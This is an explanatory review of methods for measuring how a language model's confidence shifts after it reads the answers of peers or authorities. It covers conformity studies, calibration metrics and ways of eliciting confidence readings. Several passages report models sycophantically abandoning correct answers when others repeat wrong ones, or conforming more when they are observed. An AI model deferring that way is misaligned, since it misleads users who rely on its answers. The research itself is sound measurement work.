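# Measuring how a language model's confidence changes after it sees the answers of peers or authorities

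## Why a changed answer does not show why the model changed it

Developers increasingly run several language models together, so that one model reads the others' answers before it gives its final answer. To test whether a model uses those answers well, researchers ask it a question and record its answer and its confidence. They then show it the answers of other agents or supposed experts and ask again.

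For example, a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, with a confidence of 8 out of 10. It then reads six short messages from other participants, each naming D without giving a reason. When asked the question again, it answers D.

The model may have switched from B to D for at least four reasons. It may have treated the six matching answers as evidence that D is right. It may have gone along with the group, as a person might to avoid standing out. It may have been unsure of B from the start, and would have changed its answer if simply asked again. Or repeating the letter D six times just above the place where the answer goes may have made D the more likely continuation, regardless of who supposedly wrote it. Several of these explanations may apply at once, and we can't tell from the switch alone how much each contributed.

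A model that changes its answer after seeing its peers' answers might have changed it anyway. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave exam-style questions to five instances of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and selected the questions on which the five disagreed. When each instance reconsidered these questions without seeing any other answer, it changed its answer in 37% of 5,200 cases. The rate would presumably be lower on easier questions, since disagreement is a sign that a question is hard. Still, when the same instances did see their peers' answers, 55% of the changes were in cases where the answer also changed without them, though not always to the same answer.

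When a model abandons a right answer after seeing peers repeat a wrong one, it may be treating their answers as evidence or just copying repeated text. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested six small open-weight models on peer messages with the peers removed. After reading six lines that asserted a wrong answer without naming a speaker, the models abandoned 66.5% of their initially right answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only told to double-check. Hu and Qu lean towards the explanation that models treat even unattributed assertions as evidence, rather than copying whatever text is in front of them. In a side test on two of the models, a preface describing the lines as an unrelated random string cut the rate from 97.0% to 52.0%, so the apparent credibility of the text evidently matters. But even with that preface, the two models abandoned more than half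 of their right answers, which is hard to describe as weighing evidence.

### Informational and normative influence

Psychologists met the same ambiguity in people. In the early 1950s Solomon Asch seated a volunteer among confederates who all gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and found that volunteers often gave it too. In 1955 Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, objected that researchers were using "group influence" to mean quite different things. They distinguished informational influence, which leads a person to accept what others say as evidence about reality, from normative influence, which leads a person to conform to what others expect because doing so brings approval and failing to do so brings estrangement. The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. A person can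 voice agreement with a view they disbelieve, or accept an opponent's word as evidence without wanting to agree.

Their experiment varied the social pressure but kept the wrong answers the same. Students who judged the lines face to face with the confederates made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the group. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button made 5.92. Other students, also behind partitions, were on a team that could win theatre tickets for making few errors, and they made 12.47. Asch's volunteers had averaged less than one error when they judged alone. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that the errors that persisted behind the partitions were in good part informational, since little normative pressure remained there. The inference is a little loose, because many of the students did not realise they were anonymous. But their method is what matters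 for language models. They learned about the cause of the errors by changing the circumstances, which they could not have done by inspecting any single error.

Deutsch and Gerard expected uncertainty to make people more susceptible to both normative and informational influence, and their students yielded more often when they judged the lines from memory. A finding that language models switch answers more when they are less sure therefore does not show which kind of influence caused the switch.

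*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the distinction between informational and normative conformity applies to language models, using a question with no right answer, such as whether a meeting room should display bananas or apples. The study assigned each model a private preference, told it that the other people it had asked preferred the other fruit, and varied whether the ballot was anonymous or showed names. Showing names adds no information about which fruit is better, so any extra conformity under a named ballot is hard to call informational. Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot showed names, and a fifth did so once the prompt added that the vote would affect later evaluation or that the same group would go on working together. "Normative" here describes a response to cues of being watched and judged,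 which need not mean that the model wants acceptance.

In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave nine models a private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, stated how accurate each source was, and estimated how heavily the models weighted each one. A weight of one matches Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. When clues and advisers were right only 55% of the time, the models gave the advisers' decisions a weight above 1.55 and their own clue 0.81. Zhong and colleagues call this overweighting of advisers "normative-like". The "-like" is needed because an excessive weight doesn't show whether social pressure or miscalculation caused it.

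### Deference can be rational

A model can be reasoning well when it switches to a peer's answer. Deutsch and Gerard describe someone who judges which of two lines is longer, then learns that a measuring instrument he has always found reliable gave the opposite result. He will probably change his mind, and he ought to. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *BASIL* about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. A stated opinion can be evidence, so a model that moves towards it may be updating correctly.

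Deferring to a reliable source can be rational because the source's answer is evidence, and a model whose confidence never changed would be ignoring information. The test is whether the size of the change fits the strength of that evidence. Suppose an adviser disagrees with a model's confident answer to a two-option question. The model should barely lower its confidence if the adviser is right 55% of the time on such questions, but should usually switch answers if the adviser is right 99% of the time. A title such as "senior expert" doesn't establish how strong the evidence is without a record of accuracy, and six agents that run on the same model with the same prompt may provide little more evidence than one.

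### The two-round protocol

The usual experiment has two rounds. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) is a typical example, and the case of B and D above follows its outline. In the first round, the model sees a question with its options, answers it, and rates its confidence as a whole number from 1 to 10. The prompt defines 1 as guessing, 5 as an answer that could easily be wrong, and 10 as virtual certainty. In the second round, the question and the model's first reply remain in the conversation, followed by six messages from simulated peers. The model then answers again and may keep or change its choice.

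A confidence reading is a number for how sure the model is, whether the model writes it out or the researcher calculates it. The exposure is the text inserted between the two readings, and the initial option is the answer the model chose before the exposure. A revision is a final answer that differs from the initial option. Researchers compare the result with control conditions, such as one with no peer answers, because the four explanations predict different results in those conditions.

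The simplest outcome to report is a count of revisions, sorted by whether they help. The harmful revision rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong, and the beneficial revision rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. After it sees the answers of peers or authorities, 15 of the 60 right answers become wrong and 10 of the 40 wrong answers become right. Both rates are 25%, but accuracy falls from 60% to 55% because the model started with more right answers than wrong ones. A change from one wrong answer to another is also a revision, but it counts as neither harmful nor beneficial.

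Measuring confidence as well as counting changed answers shows shifts that leave the answer unchanged. If a model's confidence in B falls from 80% to 55% and it still answers B, the count registers nothing, although one more peer might have changed its answer. Nor does the count include the effect of peers who agree with the model, since they can raise its confidence but cannot produce a revision. Confidence also shows the size of a shift. On a two-option question, a fall from 51% to 49% and a fall from 95% to 5% each count as one revision, though the second is a much larger response. The size can then be compared with a standard. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, told models how accurate an adviser was and compared the shift in confidence with the shift that the stated accuracy warranted.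 They tracked confidence in the initial option even after the model had switched to another. Otherwise, a model that went from 8 out of 10 on B to 8 out of 10 on D would seem not to have moved.

### What "belief" means here

Papers in this field often say that a model "updates its beliefs". Atwell and colleagues use "beliefs" to mean the probabilities a model gives when prompted, and "updates" to mean the changes in those probabilities when the prompt contains something new. They do not assume that these probabilities reflect an inner state.

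That usage is deliberately modest. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that it is plausible but unproven that language models have credences (degrees of belief), and that even if they do, the usual experiments may fail to track them. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models about the same case in 16 different ways, some requesting a probability and others a decision or a bet. They then tested whether one hidden number per case could predict answers they had held back. The cases came from screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles and forecasts of social science experiments. The prediction worked well for highly capable models and much less well for weaker ones. A belief in this sense is a pattern across outputs that helps to predict further outputs. That is enough to make a change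 in it worth measuring, but it does not settle whether models have credences or whether the usual experiments track them.

### Calibration, discrimination and log-odds

A change between two confidence readings is meaningful only if the readings themselves are. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A model that gives 100 answers at 70% confidence is calibrated at that level if 70 of them are right, and overconfident by 20 points if only 50 are. A model's written "8 out of 10" does not necessarily mean a probability of 80%, and Qu and colleagues decline to interpret their scale that way.

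Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its usual score is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but the quantity has a plain meaning: the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, as the formula in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) makes explicit:

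AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

Here C⁺ is the confidence of a right answer and C⁻ that of a wrong one. Suppose a model gives three right answers with confidences of 9, 8 and 6 out of 10, and two wrong answers with confidences of 8 and 5. Of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has higher confidence in four, the wrong answer has higher confidence in one, and one is a tie, which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 4.5/6, or 0.75, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Ties are frequent on a ten-point scale, so counting them as half matters.

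*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) stresses that a model's confidence can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. A model that reports 70% for every answer and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. A model that reports 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but its numbers are useless as probabilities.

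The last tool is the log-odds scale. The odds of an answer are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(p/(1−p)), which is about 1.39 for 80%, 0 for 50%, and −1.39 for 20%. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, because each further percentage point takes more evidence near certainty. The scale is useful because independent pieces of evidence add up on it. A clue that raises an answer from 50% to 80% adds 1.39, and a second, independent clue of the same strength brings the total to 2.77, which is 94%.

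In the opening case, whether the model should have switched from B to D depends on facts that the switch alone doesn't reveal, such as whether the six peers answered independently. We can treat the model's 8 out of 10 as a true 80%, and assume that only B and D are in contention and that each peer is right 70% of the time. One such peer choosing D lowers the log-odds of B by 0.85. If all six peers are independent, the model's confidence in B should fall from 80% to about 2%, so it was right to switch. If they are six copies repeating one answer, its confidence should fall only to 63%, so it should have stayed with B.

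## Ways to obtain a confidence reading

The calculation for the six peers started from 80% confidence in B, which came from treating the model's "8 out of 10" as a probability. Researchers can also calculate confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, or ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer. These methods can give different readings for the same answer, so a before-and-after study should use the same one in both rounds.

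### Asking the model for a number

Stated confidence is a reading that the model writes out. Qu and colleagues require it in the same reply as the answer, in JSON, with an option letter followed by a rating from 1 to 10. Besides defining 1, 5 and 10, their prompt describes 3 as a slight inclination, 7 as fair confidence with some doubt, and 9 as high confidence with minimal doubt. Every prompt that requests a rating includes these descriptions, known as anchors, to make ratings more comparable across questions and models. The prompt doesn't describe 2, 4, 6 or 8, so an 8 means only something between "fairly confident" and "very confident".

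A rating takes one call to the model per round and works with any model that can follow the format. When a reply doesn't fit the format, Qu and colleagues retry up to five times, each time raising the sampling temperature (which controls how random the choice of each word is) by 0.1. If every retry fails, they drop the question for that model from all conditions, so that the conditions cover the same questions.

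A percentage is easier to interpret than a rating, since it is already a probability and converts directly to log-odds. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked for a percentage alongside each answer. The models favoured multiples of five, so the readings were not much finer than ratings would have been. Some stated readings also fell below 25% on questions with four options, which makes no sense as a probability because the most likely of four options must have at least 25%.

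Models can also express confidence in words, with hedges such as "probably" or "I think". To turn hedges into numbers, Terranova and colleagues showed native speakers of seven languages 80 hedged answers in each language and asked them to mark the lowest and highest confidence that each answer seemed to convey. In English, the ranges ran from 39% to 61% on average. They then fitted a probability distribution to each expression and estimated values for new hedges from the most similar annotated ones. Because the ranges are so wide, hedges are poorly suited to detecting small changes in confidence. They are useful for studying how much confidence a reader would infer from a reply, though this varies by language. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into low-certainty phrases than speakers of the other languages did.

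*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) traces how researchers came to ask models directly for their confidence. In 2022, Lin and colleagues showed that models can learn to express calibrated uncertainty in words. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that asking instruction-trained models for their confidence could work better than calculating it from token probabilities. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues reported that stated confidence was systematically too high and depended heavily on the prompt, and that no way of asking was best in all cases.

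Later work limits how far Tian's result generalizes. Across 23 open-weight models, Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities were the best calibrated readings on multiple-choice questions and stated percentages were the worst. When models answered without options to choose from, hedging words did better than token probabilities. Most studies of peer influence use multiple-choice questions, where the case for token probabilities is stronger.

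### Reading the probabilities of the answer tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are short units of text such as a word or a single letter. Before writing each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Token-probability confidence comes from the point where the model is about to write its answer. Kumaran and colleagues told their models to reply "My answer is:a" or "My answer is:b", and recorded the logits of the two letters at the position after the colon. They then calculated:

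confidenceᵢ = exp(xᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/τ)

Here xᵢ is the logit of option i, the sum runs over all options, and τ is the temperature. With two options whose logits are 5 and 2, the leading option has a confidence of 0.95 at a temperature of 1 and 0.71 at a temperature of 3.3.

Dividing each option's probability by the total for all the options, called renormalisation, makes the readings add up to 1 even when the model also gave some probability to other tokens. Suppose it assigned 0.60 to A, 0.20 to B, 0.05 each to C and D, and the remaining 0.10 to words such as "The". Dividing each option's probability by 0.90 gives 0.67, 0.22, 0.06 and 0.06. This is harmless when the options hold most of the probability. If they hold only a small part, the model was probably about to write something other than a letter, and the renormalised readings don't show this, so the total is worth recording before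 dividing.

Commercial interfaces that expose these figures usually return log probabilities instead of logits. Log probabilities can go into the same formula unchanged because they differ from the logits by the same amount for every token, and that amount cancels.

The temperature corrects for overconfidence. Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, on 40,000 questions and chose a temperature of 3.3 because it minimised the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Dividing all the logits by this temperature pulls the probabilities closer together without changing which option is most likely.

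This correction has a large effect on measured changes in confidence. With two options, the log-odds of one option are the difference between the two logits divided by the temperature τ, so logits of 5 and 2 give log-odds of 3 at a temperature of 1 but only 0.91 at 3.3. Changes between rounds shrink by the same factor. A researcher who left the temperature at 1 would therefore record log-odds changes 3.3 times as large, and might conclude that the model overreacts to advice when its readings were too extreme. Kumaran and colleagues fitted the temperature on answers given before any advice and used it for both rounds. That temperature may not suit readings taken after an exposure, which a researcher can check by comparing second-round confidence with second-round accuracy.

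The scaling temperature affects only the researcher's calculation of confidence, unlike the sampling temperature, which affects what the model writes. Kumaran and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and scaled at 3.3. Because the answer is sampled, the model occasionally writes the less likely letter, so its initial option can start with a confidence below 50%.

If the researcher can see the logits or log probabilities, a single run gives a confidence reading for every answer option. The method works best for short, fixed answers, because in free text a low probability may reflect unusual phrasing rather than doubt about the facts. When a model reasons at length before answering, the reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model reaches the answer letter, so the probability of that letter may be close to 1 even if another run would have reached a different answer.

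### Asking the same question many times

Repeated sampling measures confidence as the share of independent runs in which the model gives a particular answer. It captures variation between runs and needs only the model's answers. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, applied it to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models filled a blank in a sentence by choosing one of four words. Each model answered each question 100 times alone, then 100 times at each of four group sizes, after seeing the answers of one, two, five or ten simulated participants.

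Every run was a new chat, so no run could affect another. The options appeared in random order, in case a model favoured a particular position, and every condition used the same 100 orders. The 396 questions required almost 198,000 runs.

A share calculated from a limited number of runs is only an estimate. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the share that unlimited runs would give, is:

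SE = √(p(1−p)/N)

where p is the share and N the number of runs. At a share of 50% and 100 runs, the standard error is 5 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison contains this error twice. For two independent shares near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so a change of 10 points on a single question could easily be chance. Averaging over questions helps: across 50 such questions, the sampling error of the mean change falls to about 1 point.

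Smaller samples give much coarser readings. Terranova and colleagues used 10 runs, which gives a standard error of 16 percentage points for a 50% share and 22 for the difference between two such shares. Meyer and colleagues compared each answer with three further ones, so their agreement score could take only four values. The standard error formula is also unreliable when the share is close to 0% or 100%. If all 100 runs give the same answer, the formula gives an error of zero, although a model that answers differently 3% of the time would produce 100 matching answers in about one of every 20 such sets of runs.

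Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's design has another source of error. Their simulated participants name whichever of two words the model chose less often in 100 runs alone, and that word's baseline share comes from the same 100 runs. If the model has no preference between the words, the less frequent one will still average about 46% by chance. In the next 100 runs its share will tend to return to 50%, with or without participants. Those 4 points are small compared with the shifts of tens of points that the study reports, but they could exceed a weaker effect. Choosing the word from one set of runs and measuring its baseline in another avoids the problem.

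Sampled confidence measures how consistently a model answers, not how likely it is to be right. A model with a firm misconception can repeat the same wrong answer in every run. The reading also depends on the sampling temperature, because near zero almost all runs give the same answer even if another answer was nearly as probable.

### Design choices that affect the change

A method that works for a single reading can still mislead when a study compares two readings. Researchers can ask for confidence with the answer or afterwards. Asking for both in one reply, as Qu and colleagues do, takes only one call. Meyer and colleagues also tried a second call, which presented the finished answer and asked for the probability that it was true. The separate call lets a researcher hold the answer fixed and vary only the question about confidence.

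A model's confidence reading can change depending on whether it is asked for with the answer or in a separate call. DeepSeek Flash, one of the two models Meyer and colleagues tested, was right 90.9% of the time, but its confidence averaged 77.6% when they asked in a separate call. The readings it gave with its answers were much closer to its accuracy. A study that took the first reading with the answer and the second in a separate call could therefore record a fall in confidence even if the peers' answers had no effect.

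The wording of the request also affects the reading. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded the confidence question in two equivalent ways, one asking for the probability of being right on a scale from 0 to 100 and the other for the probability of being wrong. Compared with the original wording, the readings moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 80%. Some of that movement may be ordinary variation between calls, but a study should avoid adding it to the effect being measured. The second prompt has to differ from the first because it introduces the peers, but the part that asks for confidence can stay the same, including the scale's anchors.

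Researchers must also decide whether to measure confidence in only the chosen answer or in every option. On a question with four options, if a model first gives B 80% and later gives D 80%, its remaining confidence in B could be anything from 0% to 20%. With only two options, it would have to be 20%. Token probabilities and repeated sampling cover every option automatically. For stated confidence, researchers can ask for a percentage for each option and rescale the numbers if they don't add up to 100. They can also ask in both rounds how likely the model's initial answer is to be right, even if the model has since switched, though this draws attention to that answer.

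Finally, the second reading can come from the same conversation or a fresh one. In Qu and colleagues' design, the model's first rating is still in the conversation when it rates its answer again. A first rating of 8 may keep the second near 8 even if the model would otherwise have written 5. Deleting the rating but keeping the answer removes this influence. Kumaran and colleagues had no rating to delete, because reading logits adds nothing to the conversation. In half of their conditions, they replaced the first answer with "xx" to measure how seeing that answer affected the model.

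A fresh conversation containing only the question and the peer or authority answers removes the first round, but it changes what the study measures. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment, the model answers only once per run, so it never revises an answer, and the study instead compares how it answers with and without seeing peers' answers. A study of whether a model abandons an answer it has already given needs to keep that answer in the conversation.

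### What providers expose

A researcher can use any of these methods with an open-weight model. With a commercial model, the provider decides which are available, and access to token probabilities has become unreliable. Google introduced log probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A developer later reported on Google's developer forum that requests to previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun to fail with a message that the models did not support the feature (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). J_Kvt reported that log probabilities were also missing for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*).

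OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for developers, lists log probabilities as an optional output, but its *Create chat completion* page warns that support for such settings varies, particularly among newer reasoning models. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers obtained log probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off.

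Some of these models returned a log probability only for the token they had written and gave an error when a developer requested two or more alternatives, though GPT-5.4 later handled 20. Without the alternatives, a researcher can't see the probability of the model's initial answer after it switches to another. Another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that the log probabilities came back empty when the developer enforced a JSON format, so researchers may have to choose between guaranteed formatting and token probabilities.

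Anthropic's interface offers fewer ways to obtain a confidence reading. *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, Anthropic's Chinese-language guide to calling Claude models through OpenAI's software, lists the log-probability field as always empty. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, reasoning is always on in these models, and developers should leave out the sampling temperature. Developers also can't start the model's reply with text such as "My answer is:" to make an answer letter come next.

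According to the same guide, a request fails if it changes earlier messages but still includes the model's reasoning from after the change. A researcher who deletes the first rating may therefore also have to delete that later reasoning, which changes more than the anchor.

For their October 2026 study, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou had no direct access to the answer distributions of the models they tested, which included GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Their remaining options were stated confidence and repeated sampling, which work with any model that returns text. Access can change without much notice, so it is sensible to send a test request before designing a study around token probabilities, and to record the exact model version and date.

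### Choosing a method

Of the two remaining options, repeated sampling costs far more than asking the model to state its confidence. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a call that uses 300 input tokens and 500 output tokens, including reasoning, costs about 2.2 cents. Asking for stated confidence before and after the exposure on each of 500 questions would cost about $22. Sampling each question 100 times before and 100 times after would cost about $2,240.

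| Method | Access needed | Calls per question, both rounds | Covers every option | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | Text only | 2 | No | Direction of change over many questions |
| Percentage | Text only | 2 | If the prompt asks | Comparison with a calculated update, after a calibration check |
| Verbal hedge | Text only, plus human judgements of hedges | 2 | No | What a reader would take from the reply |
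| Token probabilities | Logits, or log probabilities for all options | 2 | Yes | Small changes on multiple-choice questions |
| Repeated sampling | Text only | 200 at 100 runs per round | Yes | Shifts in how a closed model answers a few questions |

Temperature-scaled token probabilities are usually the best choice for an open-weight model answering multiple-choice questions. They take little compute, show changes in confidence too small to alter the answer, and still give the probability of the model's initial option after it switches to another. If the model reasons at length before answering, repeated sampling is safer.

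For a closed model, stated percentages for every option are the affordable way to cover hundreds of questions, and they provide the starting probability needed for a comparison with Bayes' rule. Sampling suits a study of how often a deployed system's answers will change, because it measures that frequency directly. A researcher who can afford only stated percentages for the full set can still sample answers to 20 or 30 of the questions to check whether they shift in the same direction as the stated percentages.

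## How far confidence readings can be trusted

Before showing a model any peer answers, researchers can check its confidence readings on questions whose answers they know. The readings should vary from one answer to the next, roughly match accuracy, and not change much when the researcher rewords the request. Readings that pass these checks may still measure something other than the chance of being right, such as how willing the model is to stand by its answer. Most of the research concerns stated confidence.

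### Readings that barely vary

Small open-weight models tend to state nearly the same high confidence in every answer, a pattern known as saturation. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and asked for a confidence percentage after each answer. Cacioli had preregistered a prediction that more than 60% of the readings would be 95% or higher. The average share was 91.7%, and the lowest for any model was 72.4%. Two models never stated a confidence below 50%, although each got at least 24% of the questions wrong.

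Cacioli applied a screen adapted from the checks for uninformative responses in clinical questionnaires. The screen splits readings at 50% and rejects a model if more than 95% of them fall on one side, or if it clearly gives high confidence to at least 95% of its wrong answers. All seven models failed. The fixed split makes the screen strict, since a model whose readings ranged from 55% for its worst answers to 100% for its best would also fail. But the problem with these seven models is also visible in the raw readings. They ranked correct answers above wrong ones slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.68, but in most of the models this depended on the 3% to 13% of readings below the ceiling.

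Recalibration can't fix saturation, where a model gives nearly all its answers the same high confidence. It replaces each confidence level with the actual accuracy of the answers given at that level. If a model gives 95% to all of 100 answers and 70 are right, every 95% becomes 70%. The average is now correct, but right and wrong answers still have the same number. Cacioli therefore treats saturation as a failure of validity, meaning that the reading doesn't measure what it is meant to. In a before-and-after study, a model that writes 95% in both rounds may have been unaffected by its peers, or its confidence may have changed without changing the number it wrote. A reading of 100% can't rise when peers agree.

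A different scale sometimes helps. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on the usual percentage scale and found that each model's three most common numbers made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its readings. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers better, after allowing for the models' accuracy. When Cacioli replaced numbers with ten verbal classes, accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models, and most replies from the other two didn't fit the format. The prompt asked for a rating of "the answer above" without reasoning, so the models may have skipped the question and given only a rating.

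Larger and newer models can saturate too. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that Google's Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 to more than 98% of its answers on a difficult multiple-choice test. When the same model chose from ten labelled classes instead, its ratings varied enough to analyse. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can also saturate. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per maths question from three small reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the confidence readings were below 50%, and those for wrong answers also bunched near the top.

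### Calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total, so bins with more answers count for more. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence in an answer and the outcome:

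Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. Its scores would depend on its readings as follows:

| Readings | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every answer | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
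| 90% for 60 answers (54 right) and 40% for the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

Recalibrating the constant 95% to 70% removes the expected calibration error (ECE) but leaves the AUROC at chance. The varied readings have the same ECE as the constant 70% but are far more useful. The Brier score reflects this difference because it depends on both calibration and discrimination, but it doesn't show which of the two is poor. It is therefore best to report the ECE, AUROC and Brier score together.

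Training can lower a model's ECE without raising its AUROC. This happened when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, with a reward based on the Brier score, because the model mostly shifted its confidence readings among a few values it used often.

A good AUROC can also mislead. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated a confidence reading that depended only on how hard each question was. It scored an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a reading would be useless for judging a switch from B to D, because it would give both answers the same confidence.

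A model's stated confidence depends only weakly on which answer it is rating. Xia and colleagues sampled several answers to each open-ended question and found that stated confidence differed by only 3 to 8 points more, on a 100-point scale, between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning, depending on the dataset. When they instead asked the model whether the answer was true and measured the probability of the token "True", the figure was 18 to 28 points. A researcher can run a similar check on multiple-choice questions by asking for confidence in each option separately.

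### Overconfidence and the hard-easy effect

ECE ignores the direction of the error, so researchers also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measured it in a preregistered study of 11 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The results varied widely by task, with the models overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

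Since those tasks differ in more than difficulty, Michael and colleagues devised a task in which only the difficulty varies. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from US life tables. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for a margin of 1 year, where the actual probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a margin of 20 years, where the actual probability was 92.0%.

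In the hard-easy effect, which psychologists have documented in people since the 1970s, confidence is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. This happens when confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

The reasoning models did much better on this task. Their confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models, and their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150. But difficulty is unusually easy to judge in this task because the question includes the margin of error. Errors in recalled facts are harder to detect. Wang and colleagues found that their trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help either. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites work by Lacombe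 and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident.

Overconfidence also varies widely between models. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the gap between confidence and accuracy on standard tasks ranged from −2.5 points for a Claude model to 40.8 points for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. A correction fitted to one model therefore may not suit another, or even the same model on harder questions, because of the hard-easy effect.

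This matters for peer experiments because researchers often select questions on which models disagree, and those tend to be hard. In the earlier example of B and D, a model that is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence should keep B after reading six copies of one peer's answer. If it is right only 60% of the time, it should switch, because its confidence in B should fall to 39%. A researcher who assumed the 80% was accurate would count that switch as excessive deference.

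### Sensitivity to wording

In tests by Meyer and colleagues, small rewordings moved stated confidence by 4 to 8 points. Xia and colleagues kept the answer the same and tested a wider range of ways to ask for confidence. They used scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 100% and 0 to 10, the words "probability", "confidence" and "certainty", and lists of phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". They converted every reply to a scale from 0 to 1.

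The robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence readings for the same answer. Varying the confidence question gave a score of 0.913, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9 points out of 100. Rewording only the instruction to answer gave 0.986, or a standard deviation of just over 1 point. Most of the instability therefore came from changes to the confidence question. Readings from different numerical prompts were closer to one another than to readings from verbal prompts, and larger models were more consistent than smaller ones.

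*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that when studies change a prompt, they usually also change the answer whose confidence they measure. Xia and colleagues avoided this by rewording the confidence question after the model had answered. When they reworded the answer instructions, they compared confidence only where the answers were equivalent.

A high robustness score does not by itself show that a reading is good, because a model that always says 95% would score a perfect 1. The average can also hide large swings on single questions. In one example from Xia and colleagues, a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model gave the same answer under ten wordings of the instruction to answer, but stated complete confidence five times and zero confidence five times. Researchers can measure such swings in the model under study by repeating the first round with a reworded confidence question.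 If confidence typically changes no more than this after the exposure, the changes may have little to do with the peers.

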